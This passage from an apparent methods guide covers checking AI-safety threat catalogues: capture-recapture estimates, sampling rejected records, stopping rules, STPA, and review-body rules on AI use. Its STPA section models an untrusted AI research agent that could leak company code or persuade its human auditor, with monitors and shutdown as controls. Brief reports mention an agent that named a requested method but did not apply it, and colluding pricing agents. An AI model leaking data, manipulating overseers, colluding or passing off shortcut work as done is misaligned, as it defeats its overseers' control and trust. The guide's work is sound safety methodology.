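| People and a model, but the reviewer overlooks 10 matches | 60 | 80 | 30 | 160 | 50 |

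The two similar models found 90 of an estimated 91 threats between them, but that estimate could be too low because the models may have learned the same familiar threats and have the same gaps. They could produce exactly the same lists if there were really 150 threats. The better formula has the same problem. It estimates that about 2 threats are missing, with a standard deviation of 1.6, which looks precise because the calculation allows for chance but not for shared errors.

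False entries, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is perfect and the other contains false entries, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the second list's precision. In the table, three quarters of the model's original 80 entries apply, and leaving in the others raises the estimate from 90 to 120. A team should therefore remove inapplicable threats before comparing the lists.

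Matching entries correctly matters even more, because overlooking 10 matches raises the estimated number of missing threats from 20 to 50. Titles and identifiers usually show whether two records are the same paper. Threats are harder to match, because one list may use "data leak" where the other uses "privacy failure", and somebody has to decide whether those are the same threat.

The review of gaze research gives a rough test of the method on real data. The review's lead found 262 of the eligible studies and the first GPT-5.4 run found 261, with 216 in common. This gives an estimated total of 317, one more than the 316 the team counted, although that count may be slightly low. The two GPT-5.4 runs had 247 studies in common, which gives an estimate of only 277. The method therefore worked much better with a person and a model than with the same model twice.

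Capture-recapture is therefore worth trying for threats, but a small estimate of what is missing isn't a reason to stop looking. A large estimate is more useful because it either reveals a gap or shows that the entries need better matching. People should also do the calculation themselves. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was told to use capture-recapture to estimate how many different documents several collections contained. The agent named the method but scaled up a small sample instead, and never used the overlap data it had already downloaded.

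### Sampling the rejected records

The most reliable way to estimate how many relevant studies screening missed is to check a random sample of the rejected records. Suppose a model rejects 10,000 records and a person checks 300 of them without finding a relevant one. If 1% of the rejected records were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The person can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected records are relevant, but that could still mean about 100 missed records.

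Whether 100 missed records are a serious problem depends on how many the review found. If it found 200, its recall could be as low as 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. If it found 2,000, the same clean sample would mean a recall of at least 95%. Readers need the recall as well as the error rate among rejected records, because a 1% error rate sounds tiny even when the review may have missed a third of the relevant records.

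A better guarantee takes far more work. The table shows the results of a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari for the same 10,000 rejected records and 200 relevant papers found.

| Rejected records checked, with none relevant | Relevant records that could remain | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 100 | 67% |
| About 1,220 | 22 | 90% |
| About 2,380 | 10 | 95% |
| 9,500 | 0 | 100% |

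To rule out even one missed paper, a person would have to check nearly all the papers the model rejected. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that in the best case, when no papers were missed, no cleverer way of choosing which ones to check can reduce the work by much. The number of checks also grows with the number of rejected papers, so it may take less work to have the model keep more doubtful papers and leave fewer to sample.

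If one of the 300 sampled records is relevant, the limit rises to about 160 remaining relevant records, and recall could be as low as 56%. The team would then probably improve the prompt and screen again, which is sensible, but it would need a new random sample to test the new prompt. It would have used the old sample to design that prompt, so a good result on that sample would be weak evidence that the prompt works on other records.

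The calculation also assumes that the person checking the sample makes no mistakes. The human screeners in the gaze review missed more than a sixth of the eligible studies when screening titles and abstracts. If the checker recognises only 80% of relevant papers, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out a rate of relevant papers above about 1.25% instead of 1%, and the lowest possible recall falls from 67% to about 62%. Reading the full text of the sampled papers would help the checker recognise more of the relevant ones. Sampling rejected records cannot reveal papers that the search never found.

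Only some steps in building a threat catalogue leave a set of items the model set aside, which a team can check. The team can sample the threats a model deleted as inapplicable, the incidents it marked as fitting no category, or the passages in which it found no risk. It cannot sample threats that nobody thought of.

### When to stop screening

Reviewers who work down a ranked list of records need a rule for when to stop. The simplest is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. The MIT team required 50, among other conditions. Such a run is weak evidence by itself, because if the unread records were in random order and 2% of them were relevant, the next 50 would still all be irrelevant about 36% of the time.

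Other rules aim for a target recall. The extension by Kataoka and colleagues offers one by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, which statistically tests whether reviewers can be 95% confident that they have found, say, 99% of the relevant records. Another starts with a few relevant studies chosen at random, and reviewers keep screening until all of them have appeared in the ranking.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose that reviewers stop looking for studies once the conclusion is settled, regardless of what share of the relevant studies they have found. They used reviews of medical tests and asked whether each test detects more than 75% of the people who have the disease. Each relevant study updates the estimate of that percentage and its margin of error. Under their more successful rule, the reviewer stops once the whole range within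 the margin of error is on one side of 75%. They also applied the rule to false positives, with a threshold of 10%.

The stopping method was tested on 135 sets of results to see how often the conclusion at the stopping point agreed with the conclusion from all the studies. The table compares it with a "knee" rule, which stops when relevant studies start to turn up much less often.

| Rule and question | Same conclusion as all the studies | Records left unread | Relevant studies found |
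|---|---|---|---|
| Settled conclusion, false positives | 97.0% | 85% | 31% |
| Settled conclusion, disease detected | 92.6% | 74% | 42% |
| Knee, false positives | 99.3% | 75% | 91% |
| Knee, disease detected | 98.1% | 75% | 91% |

The new rule usually reached the right conclusion with fewer than half of the relevant studies. But its advantage over the knee rule is smaller than the paper suggests. On the question of detecting disease, the knee rule saved just as much reading and was right more often. The new rule was better at continuing when even the full evidence was too weak for a confident answer. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that the new rule may stop too early or too late when there are few studies or their results are skewed.

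A threat catalogue can miss a danger entirely if the review stops after 40 papers, because the 41st may be the only one that describes it. By contrast, stopping early is reasonable when estimating an average, because each new study changes it less. If a test's average detection rate is 80% across 40 equal-sized studies, another study of the same size with a rate of 60% lowers the average only to 79.5%.

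In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), Fletcher and Stevenson give a more general rule that helps explain the difference. A reviewer should read another document only if the chance that it contains evidence that matters to the decision, multiplied by the value of knowing the truth, exceeds the cost of reading it. If a paper costs $5 to read and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing an important new threat, reading it is worthwhile if knowing about the threat would be worth more than $10,000, as it clearly would be for a danger that could kill people.

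They apply this rule to patents as well as medical reviews. A patent examiner can stop after finding a single earlier invention that rules out the application. Similarly, if a safety team only has to decide whether to release a product, one sufficiently serious threat may be enough to say no. But if the team wants to know which safeguards to build, it can't assume that the first threat it finds is the only one.

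Stopping a search because a model is finding little new is also risky. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models look for bugs in 12 parts of Windows. Grok found 18 new bugs in the first of three stages with equal budgets, 6 in the second and 1 in the third, for a total of 25. Another model, Sol, found 116 in the same software, so Grok's falling count did not mean that hardly any bugs were left.

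Across all the runs, the number of bugs a model found was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with the number of different functions it inspected. Similarly, a log of a model opening every paper on a subject is poor evidence that it found every threat in them.

A team can still use the settled-conclusion rule as a stopping rule for a number in a risk register, such as how often a certain attack succeeds, because that number is an average. The team will usually stop adding to the list of threats itself because time or money has run out, and it should state this in the catalogue.

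### Deriving hazards from a model of the system

All the checks so far depend on papers, incidents or somebody's list. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in industries such as aviation and rail, starts from the system instead. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to sensitive code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent.

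The analysis has four stages. The analyst first sets the scope and lists the losses to prevent, such as the loss of the company's code, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, with arrows for commands and feedback. The diagram includes the agent's users, the programs that monitor the agent, the human auditor and the team that can shut the agent down.

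In the third stage, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table shows each one for the command to shut down the agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team leaves the agent running while code is leaking |
| Giving it causes harm | The team shuts down the agent when nothing has leaked |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team waits too long after an attempted leak |
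| It lasts too long or not long enough | The team keeps the agent off long after fixing the problem |

Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. The team might delay a shutdown because it is under pressure to finish its research. The human auditor might approve harmful work because the agent can communicate with the auditor and is persuasive. The second scenario combines a technical weakness with a human one, so someone who checked the software and the staff separately could easily overlook it.

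An analyst can identify these scenarios without a published paper or a past incident, so STPA can find threats that a literature review would miss. It also gives the analyst a fixed set of boxes to fill, 96 for a system with 24 commands. Mylius argues that dividing the work into small, defined questions makes it easier to give to a language model. This division also makes the model's answers easier to check, because a person can review the boxes it marked as harmless or, in a large system, a sample of them, as with rejected records.

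STPA can still miss threats, because it depends on what goes into the first two stages. Mylius took the starting list of 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed. All six losses in the example are to the company, such as damage to its reputation or finances, though he notes that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. If nobody lists harm to the public as a loss, analysts have no reason to look for its causes in the later stages. The analysis will also have no boxes for a person or program missing from the diagram.

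The example shows how to apply STPA to frontier AI, but it doesn't measure how many hazards the method finds or misses. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Knowing about these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of those services, and engineers know far more about how they fail than anyone knows about how advanced AI fails.

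The tools that carry out these analyses can have hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes language models using STPA on the tool that runs them. The hazards they raised include a model call that nobody logs, two parts of an analysis coming from different model versions without anyone noticing, a report being emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors, and someone altering the description of a system to steer the analysis. Any of these could also affect a literature review by language models, and none would be visible in the finished text.

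### The checks compared

| Check | What it can detect | What it assumes | Use for threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Known items that the search, model or catalogue missed | The known items resemble the unknown ones and come from another source | Partial, because it contains only threats that somebody has found |
| System with known flaws | Known flaws that a tool fails to list | The flaws are realistic and the model hasn't seen them in training | Good for security flaws in a product, poor for risks to society |
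| Planted items | Overlooked dangers, or false entries that reviewers accept | The planted items are about as hard to spot as real ones | Good for testing whether a model or person recognises a threat, weak for new threats |
| Two independent reviewers | One reviewer's mistakes and unclear criteria | The reviewers make different mistakes and don't see each other's answers | Good for judging entries, but finding gaps requires separate lists |
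| Capture-recapture | The approximate number of items on neither list | Independent lists, equally findable items, no false entries and correct matching | Possible, but similar models make the catalogue look too complete |
| Sample of rejected records | Relevant records lost in screening | A random sample, correct judgements and a new sample after every change | Only for threats, incidents or passages that someone has rejected |
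| Stopping rule based on target recall | Whether enough of the relevant records have turned up | The rule's estimate of what remains unread is accurate | Useful for screening papers about threats, but even high recall can miss a rare one |
| Stopping when the conclusion is settled | Whether more studies are likely to change an answer | The question has one answer to which every study contributes | Suitable for a rate in a risk register, unsuitable for the list of threats |
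| STPA | Hazards that follow from how people and machines control a system | The losses, starting hazards and control diagram are complete | Good for a particular system, including threats that no paper describes |

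## Dividing the work between people and models

Most of these checks need people, so a team that uses a model still has to decide where to spend its own time. Systematic reviewers have the most detailed rules for this. Four organisations published a joint position in November 2025: Cochrane, an international network best known for reviews of medical treatments; the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy; JBI, a health research organisation at the University of Adelaide; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

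### What the review organisations require

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) says that review authors are responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI if they can show that it won't make the review less rigorous, and people have to oversee it. Griffith University's *Responsible use of generative AI in systematic reviews* (2026) points out that review authors can't share this responsibility with an AI system by naming it as a co-author.

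Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies or what its results were. This applies even if a reviewer makes every final decision after seeing the model's suggestion. Authors generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar. They should give the tool's name and version, the dates and tasks it was used for, the evidence that it suits the review, its limitations, and any financial interest they have in it. Flemyng and colleagues also ask authors to publish their prompts and the model's outputs where practical.

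The four organisations support a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). The first version was posted in September 2024 and later split into three papers, according to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The 2026 edition sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces. The examples in the table also draw on Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* and on *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, in which the software company Nested Knowledge gives its own interpretation of RAISE.

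| Category | What reviewers have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acknowledge limitations and possible biases | Using an AI agent to get a first sense of the literature, but not for the formal search |
| Human verification required | Check the output, usually by reading all of it | Proposing a review question |
| Validation within the review required | Measure how well the tool does on this review | Screening papers, extracting data |
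| Exploratory and supplementary | Rework the output extensively, or use it only in addition to the established process | Drafting a search strategy |
| Not acceptable | Avoid relying on the output | Having a language model combine results across studies |

A reviewer can verify a model's output or validate the model itself. For example, a reviewer might verify a model's 40 proposed search terms by reading them all. To validate a model for screening, the reviewer measures how many relevant papers it keeps among abstracts that people have already screened, and can then let it screen other abstracts without reading them too. According to Flemyng in *Right tool, right job*, language models always need either verification or validation because nobody understands their inner workings well enough.

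Published tests on a similar subject can help to justify a tool, as can an earlier review that justified using it well. Relying on an earlier review is convenient but risky, because a weak justification could pass from one review to the next, just as a bad citation passes between threat catalogues. Authors who are unsure may need to pilot the tool on their own review.

There is no agreed score at which a tool is good enough. RAISE's example of a standard is performance comparable to people's, but people make mistakes too. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

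The rules fit the literature-review part of a threat catalogue fairly well. Drafting the threats is harder to classify, because the team would need a complete list to validate a model's list against. It is probably closest to exploratory use, so a model's list can add to the team's own list but shouldn't replace it.

Thomas and Hair also warn that summarising is not the same as synthesising. A model could summarise one experiment in which trading agents fixed prices and another in which chatbots cooperated in a game, but somebody would still have to decide whether the two are evidence of the same threat.

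### Cochrane's test of two tools

Cochrane is running a study called CESAR to find out how well AI tools work in real reviews. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study compares the tools with the usual process for screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. The researchers can drop a tool that does badly and add a new one without restarting the study, as in some drug trials.

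Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a planned study of 10 to 15 updates to existing Cochrane reviews. Each tool will be tested both with people and alone. The team will repeat the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see whether the results change, and will grade errors by whether they could lead to a wrong conclusion.

A tool has to leave the study if its measured result is worse than a minimum, or if even an optimistic estimate of its performance falls short of a target. Flemyng gives these limits:

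| Measure | Minimum | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Irrelevant papers rejected (full text only) | 50% | 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in data extraction | No more than 3% | No more than 2% |
| Usability score | 57 | 75 |

Gartlehner gives slightly different limits for data extraction, including a minimum recall of 90%. The screening limits come from a survey of what people expect of AI in reviews, and they are demanding by human standards. The lead of the gaze review found 82.9% of the eligible studies when screening alone, and even an optimistic estimate, about 87%, is well below the 95% target. CESAR would have dropped the lead. The lead and the students together kept 98.1%, so the target is closer to what two people can achieve.

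A tool can also stay in the study but be too unreliable to use alone, because the two screening limits are meant to remove clearly bad tools. For example, a tool that found 17 of 20 relevant papers would pass both limits, because its true recall could be as high as 97%.

Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his affiliations, has a partnership with Nested Knowledge that includes an equity investment. He has no personal relationship with either tool's developer. The advance plan and fixed limits partly protect against bias, though people still have to judge how serious each error is.

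Cochrane planned to have results from CESAR in the latter part of 2026, and the University for Continuing Education Krems lists 30 November as the project's end date. The plan published in August gives the design but no results. Because CESAR covers health reviews, its results will be only a rough guide for AI safety reviews, where the terms are less settled.

### How much a human check helps

There is good evidence that models need human help. King's College London quotes a 2025 systematic review by Clark and colleagues, which concluded that the evidence did not support using generative AI in reviews without human involvement. This doesn't prove the common claim that delegation is safe as long as a person checks the result. Whether a check is enough depends on what the person looks at.

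Having a person check only the papers a model kept can raise precision, but it cannot raise recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are relevant, and a model keeps 120 papers, of which 80 are relevant. If a person removes the 40 irrelevant ones, precision rises from 67% to 100%. Recall stays at 80%, because the 20 missed papers are among the 880 that nobody checked. If the person also removes four relevant papers by mistake, recall falls to 76%.

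In data extraction, too, a person who compares each number on a form with the paper will find invented numbers but not outcomes that the model left out. To find those, they have to read the paper and work out what belongs on the form. In the British company reports, people checked the model's tags for harm that had already happened and found that all of them were wrong, but this check couldn't reveal real cases that the model had left untagged.

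Having a person read every paper helps only if they don't just accept the model's answer. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person who screens abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and they suggest AI as a second reviewer. Suppose the model misses 20% of relevant papers, its errors are independent of the person's, and the team keeps every paper that either of them would include. The team would miss 2.6% of relevant papers. If the person saw the model's rejections and agreed with half of them without checking, the team would miss 11.3%. If they agreed with about 60% this way, the team would do no better than the person alone.

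Experts in the *RiskNet* and LITMUS studies could see the model's labels, and their high agreement with the model may reflect this kind of deference. But neither study hid the labels from a random group of reviewers, so the experts may have agreed with the model because it was right.

CESAR could provide better evidence because it tests each tool both alone and with people. If people working with a tool miss almost the same papers as the tool does by itself, the people are adding little. A team can run a smaller test by showing reviewers the model's answers for a random half of the records and hiding them for the other half. If reviewers reject more relevant papers when they can see the model's rejections, the team should hide the answers.

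The best evidence for combining people and models comes from reviewers who worked separately, as the lead and GPT-5.4 did in the gaze review. Their good combined result therefore supports using a model as an independent reviewer more than it supports having a person approve the model's decisions.

The benefit also depends on the task. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on AI-assisted searching, reports that combining human and model judgements may improve simple checklist appraisals of studies, but the benefit falls sharply when the judgement depends on context. Deciding whether a threat applies to a system is usually closer to the second kind. The wiki also notes that writing prompts and checking outputs can use up the time a tool saves.

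### Hazards in the tool itself

Even a careful reviewer can't tell from a finished list that a different model produced half of it. In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* proposed applying STPA to the AI tool that performs the analysis. The paper treated the language model, the error-checking software and the engineer in charge as parts of one system.

If nobody logs a model call in a literature review, a paper could be rejected with no record of the prompt that led to the rejection. The team's remedy is to log every call with its time, model and settings.

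A tool may also use different model versions for parts of the same analysis. For example, a provider might update a model halfway through screening, and the new version might miss more papers, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on the depression records. The remedy is to record the model version for every run.

The team's software for comparing models first matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same part of a system. Matching by shared words worked better, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compared meanings. Software that compares two threat lists could similarly make them look much more different than they are.

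The analysis produced eight rules for running the tool and 21 for what it writes. To test whether the rules followed from the tool's design, the team had models analyse a description of it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together raised all eight rules for running the tool, while two older OpenAI models raised three. The Claude models also raised all eight for a second tool, which checks code, although its description never mentioned logging or fixed versions. A program counted the rules by looking for keywords, so the models may have mentioned these subjects without understanding them.

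Adding the 21 writing rules to the prompt raised the average safety score on 20 difficult requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight running rules made no measurable difference. This is unsurprising, because rules about logs and versions don't affect individual answers. They make errors easier to trace, but the experiment didn't test whether they reduce errors in a finished analysis.

Two features of the tool would need to change for a literature review. By default, it stores only a digital fingerprint of each prompt, which can prove that the prompt hasn't changed but doesn't let anyone read it. Review authors should keep the full text, since under the joint position they should publish prompts where practical. The tool also used the label "not applicable" for eight answers that DeepSeek V3 had cut short. The log shows what happened, but "no answer" would be a safer label because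 a reader who sees only the analysis could think "not applicable" means there is no hazard.

The tool also always lets the engineer read a draft, but it blocks the PDF and email versions while known errors remain, unless the engineer gives a written reason. A team could copy this by holding back publication of a threat catalogue until someone has dealt with every unopened source.

### Example: threats from multi-agent systems

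Suppose three people want to catalogue threats that arise when several AI agents interact. They expect to screen 1,500 records and finish with about 60 threats, each with two sources. The hours in the table are rough estimates. The screening hours are based on the pace of the gaze review, whose lead took almost 20 hours to screen 1,131 records.

| Step | Error it addresses | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
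| Each person lists threats before seeing the model's list | Missing threats, people being influenced by the model's list | 6 | Mostly judgement |
| The model lists threats from several prompts, and people match the lists | Missing threats, duplicates | 6 | Some evidence that varied prompts give more varied answers |
| The model searches under several terms and follows citations | Missed studies | 8 | Evidence from other reviews |
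| The model and a person screen every record separately | Missed studies, shared errors | 27 | Evidence from other fields |
| A second person settles disagreements | Wrong decisions, unclear criteria | 7 | Established review practice |
| One person reads 20 papers in full without seeing the model's notes | Threats left out of the notes | 10 | Judgement |
| Two people separately decide whether each threat applies | Inapplicable threats | 4 | Established review practice, plus judgement |
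| Someone opens every cited source | Fabricated and unsupported citations | 10 | Strong evidence |
| The team records prompts, versions and exclusions | Errors that nobody can trace | 3 | Required for reviews, but the effect on errors is untested |

The total is 81 hours, or 27 per person, not counting the time to write the catalogue. Using the model would probably cost little compared with those hours.

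The people write their own lists first because seeing the model's list could influence what they think of. One of them might know from work that two companies' purchasing agents can agree on a contract clause that neither company would accept. After reading 50 threats about hacking and misinformation, the same person might add only more examples of hacking. Separate lists also let the team estimate how many threats everyone missed.

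This step is especially important for multi-agent systems because few published frameworks include their risks. The search will probably find experiments and a few incidents, but few ready-made lists. The model should therefore search both for "multi-agent" and for particular problems, such as collusion, agents passing on malicious instructions, and failures spreading from one agent to another. It should also look at blog posts and company reports.

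For screening, the model receives about 100 records at a time and keeps any that are unclear. A person screens the same records without seeing the model's decisions. Disagreements go to a second person, who sees both reasons but not which one came from the model. If the abstract doesn't settle the question, the team reads the paper. An unusable answer from the model counts as a disagreement, so a formatting error can't remove a study. In the gaze review, the lead and the students disagreed on 27% of the records. At that rate, about 400 records would go to the second person.

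The model then notes each threat in the papers that pass, with a quotation and a page number. Checking those notes would catch threats that the papers don't describe. Having someone read 20 papers separately is the only step that shows how many threats the model left out. If it missed several, the team should improve the model's instructions and test them on different papers.

When someone opens a source, they need to check the conditions as well as the claim. If a paper reports that two pricing agents colluded in a simulated market with no other sellers, "AI agents will collude" is too broad a summary. The catalogue entry should mention the simulation and the lack of other sellers, so that nobody later treats the result as a measured risk in real markets.

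The record of exclusions should include a reason for every deleted threat, such as "These agents can't exchange messages or affect each other's work". It should also list which model version proposed, screened or sorted each item, so the team can find the affected entries if a version turns out to have a problem.

A team with less time could drop the separate human screening and the settling of disagreements. This would save about 34 hours, or 42% of the total, and the team could use some of that time to check a sample of the model's rejections. Cutting the 10 hours for opening sources would be a mistake, since even leading research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. The six hours for the team's own lists are also worth keeping, although the evidence for that step is weaker. If the team skips that step and later wants such a list, it will need to find someone who hasn't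 seen the model's list to write one.
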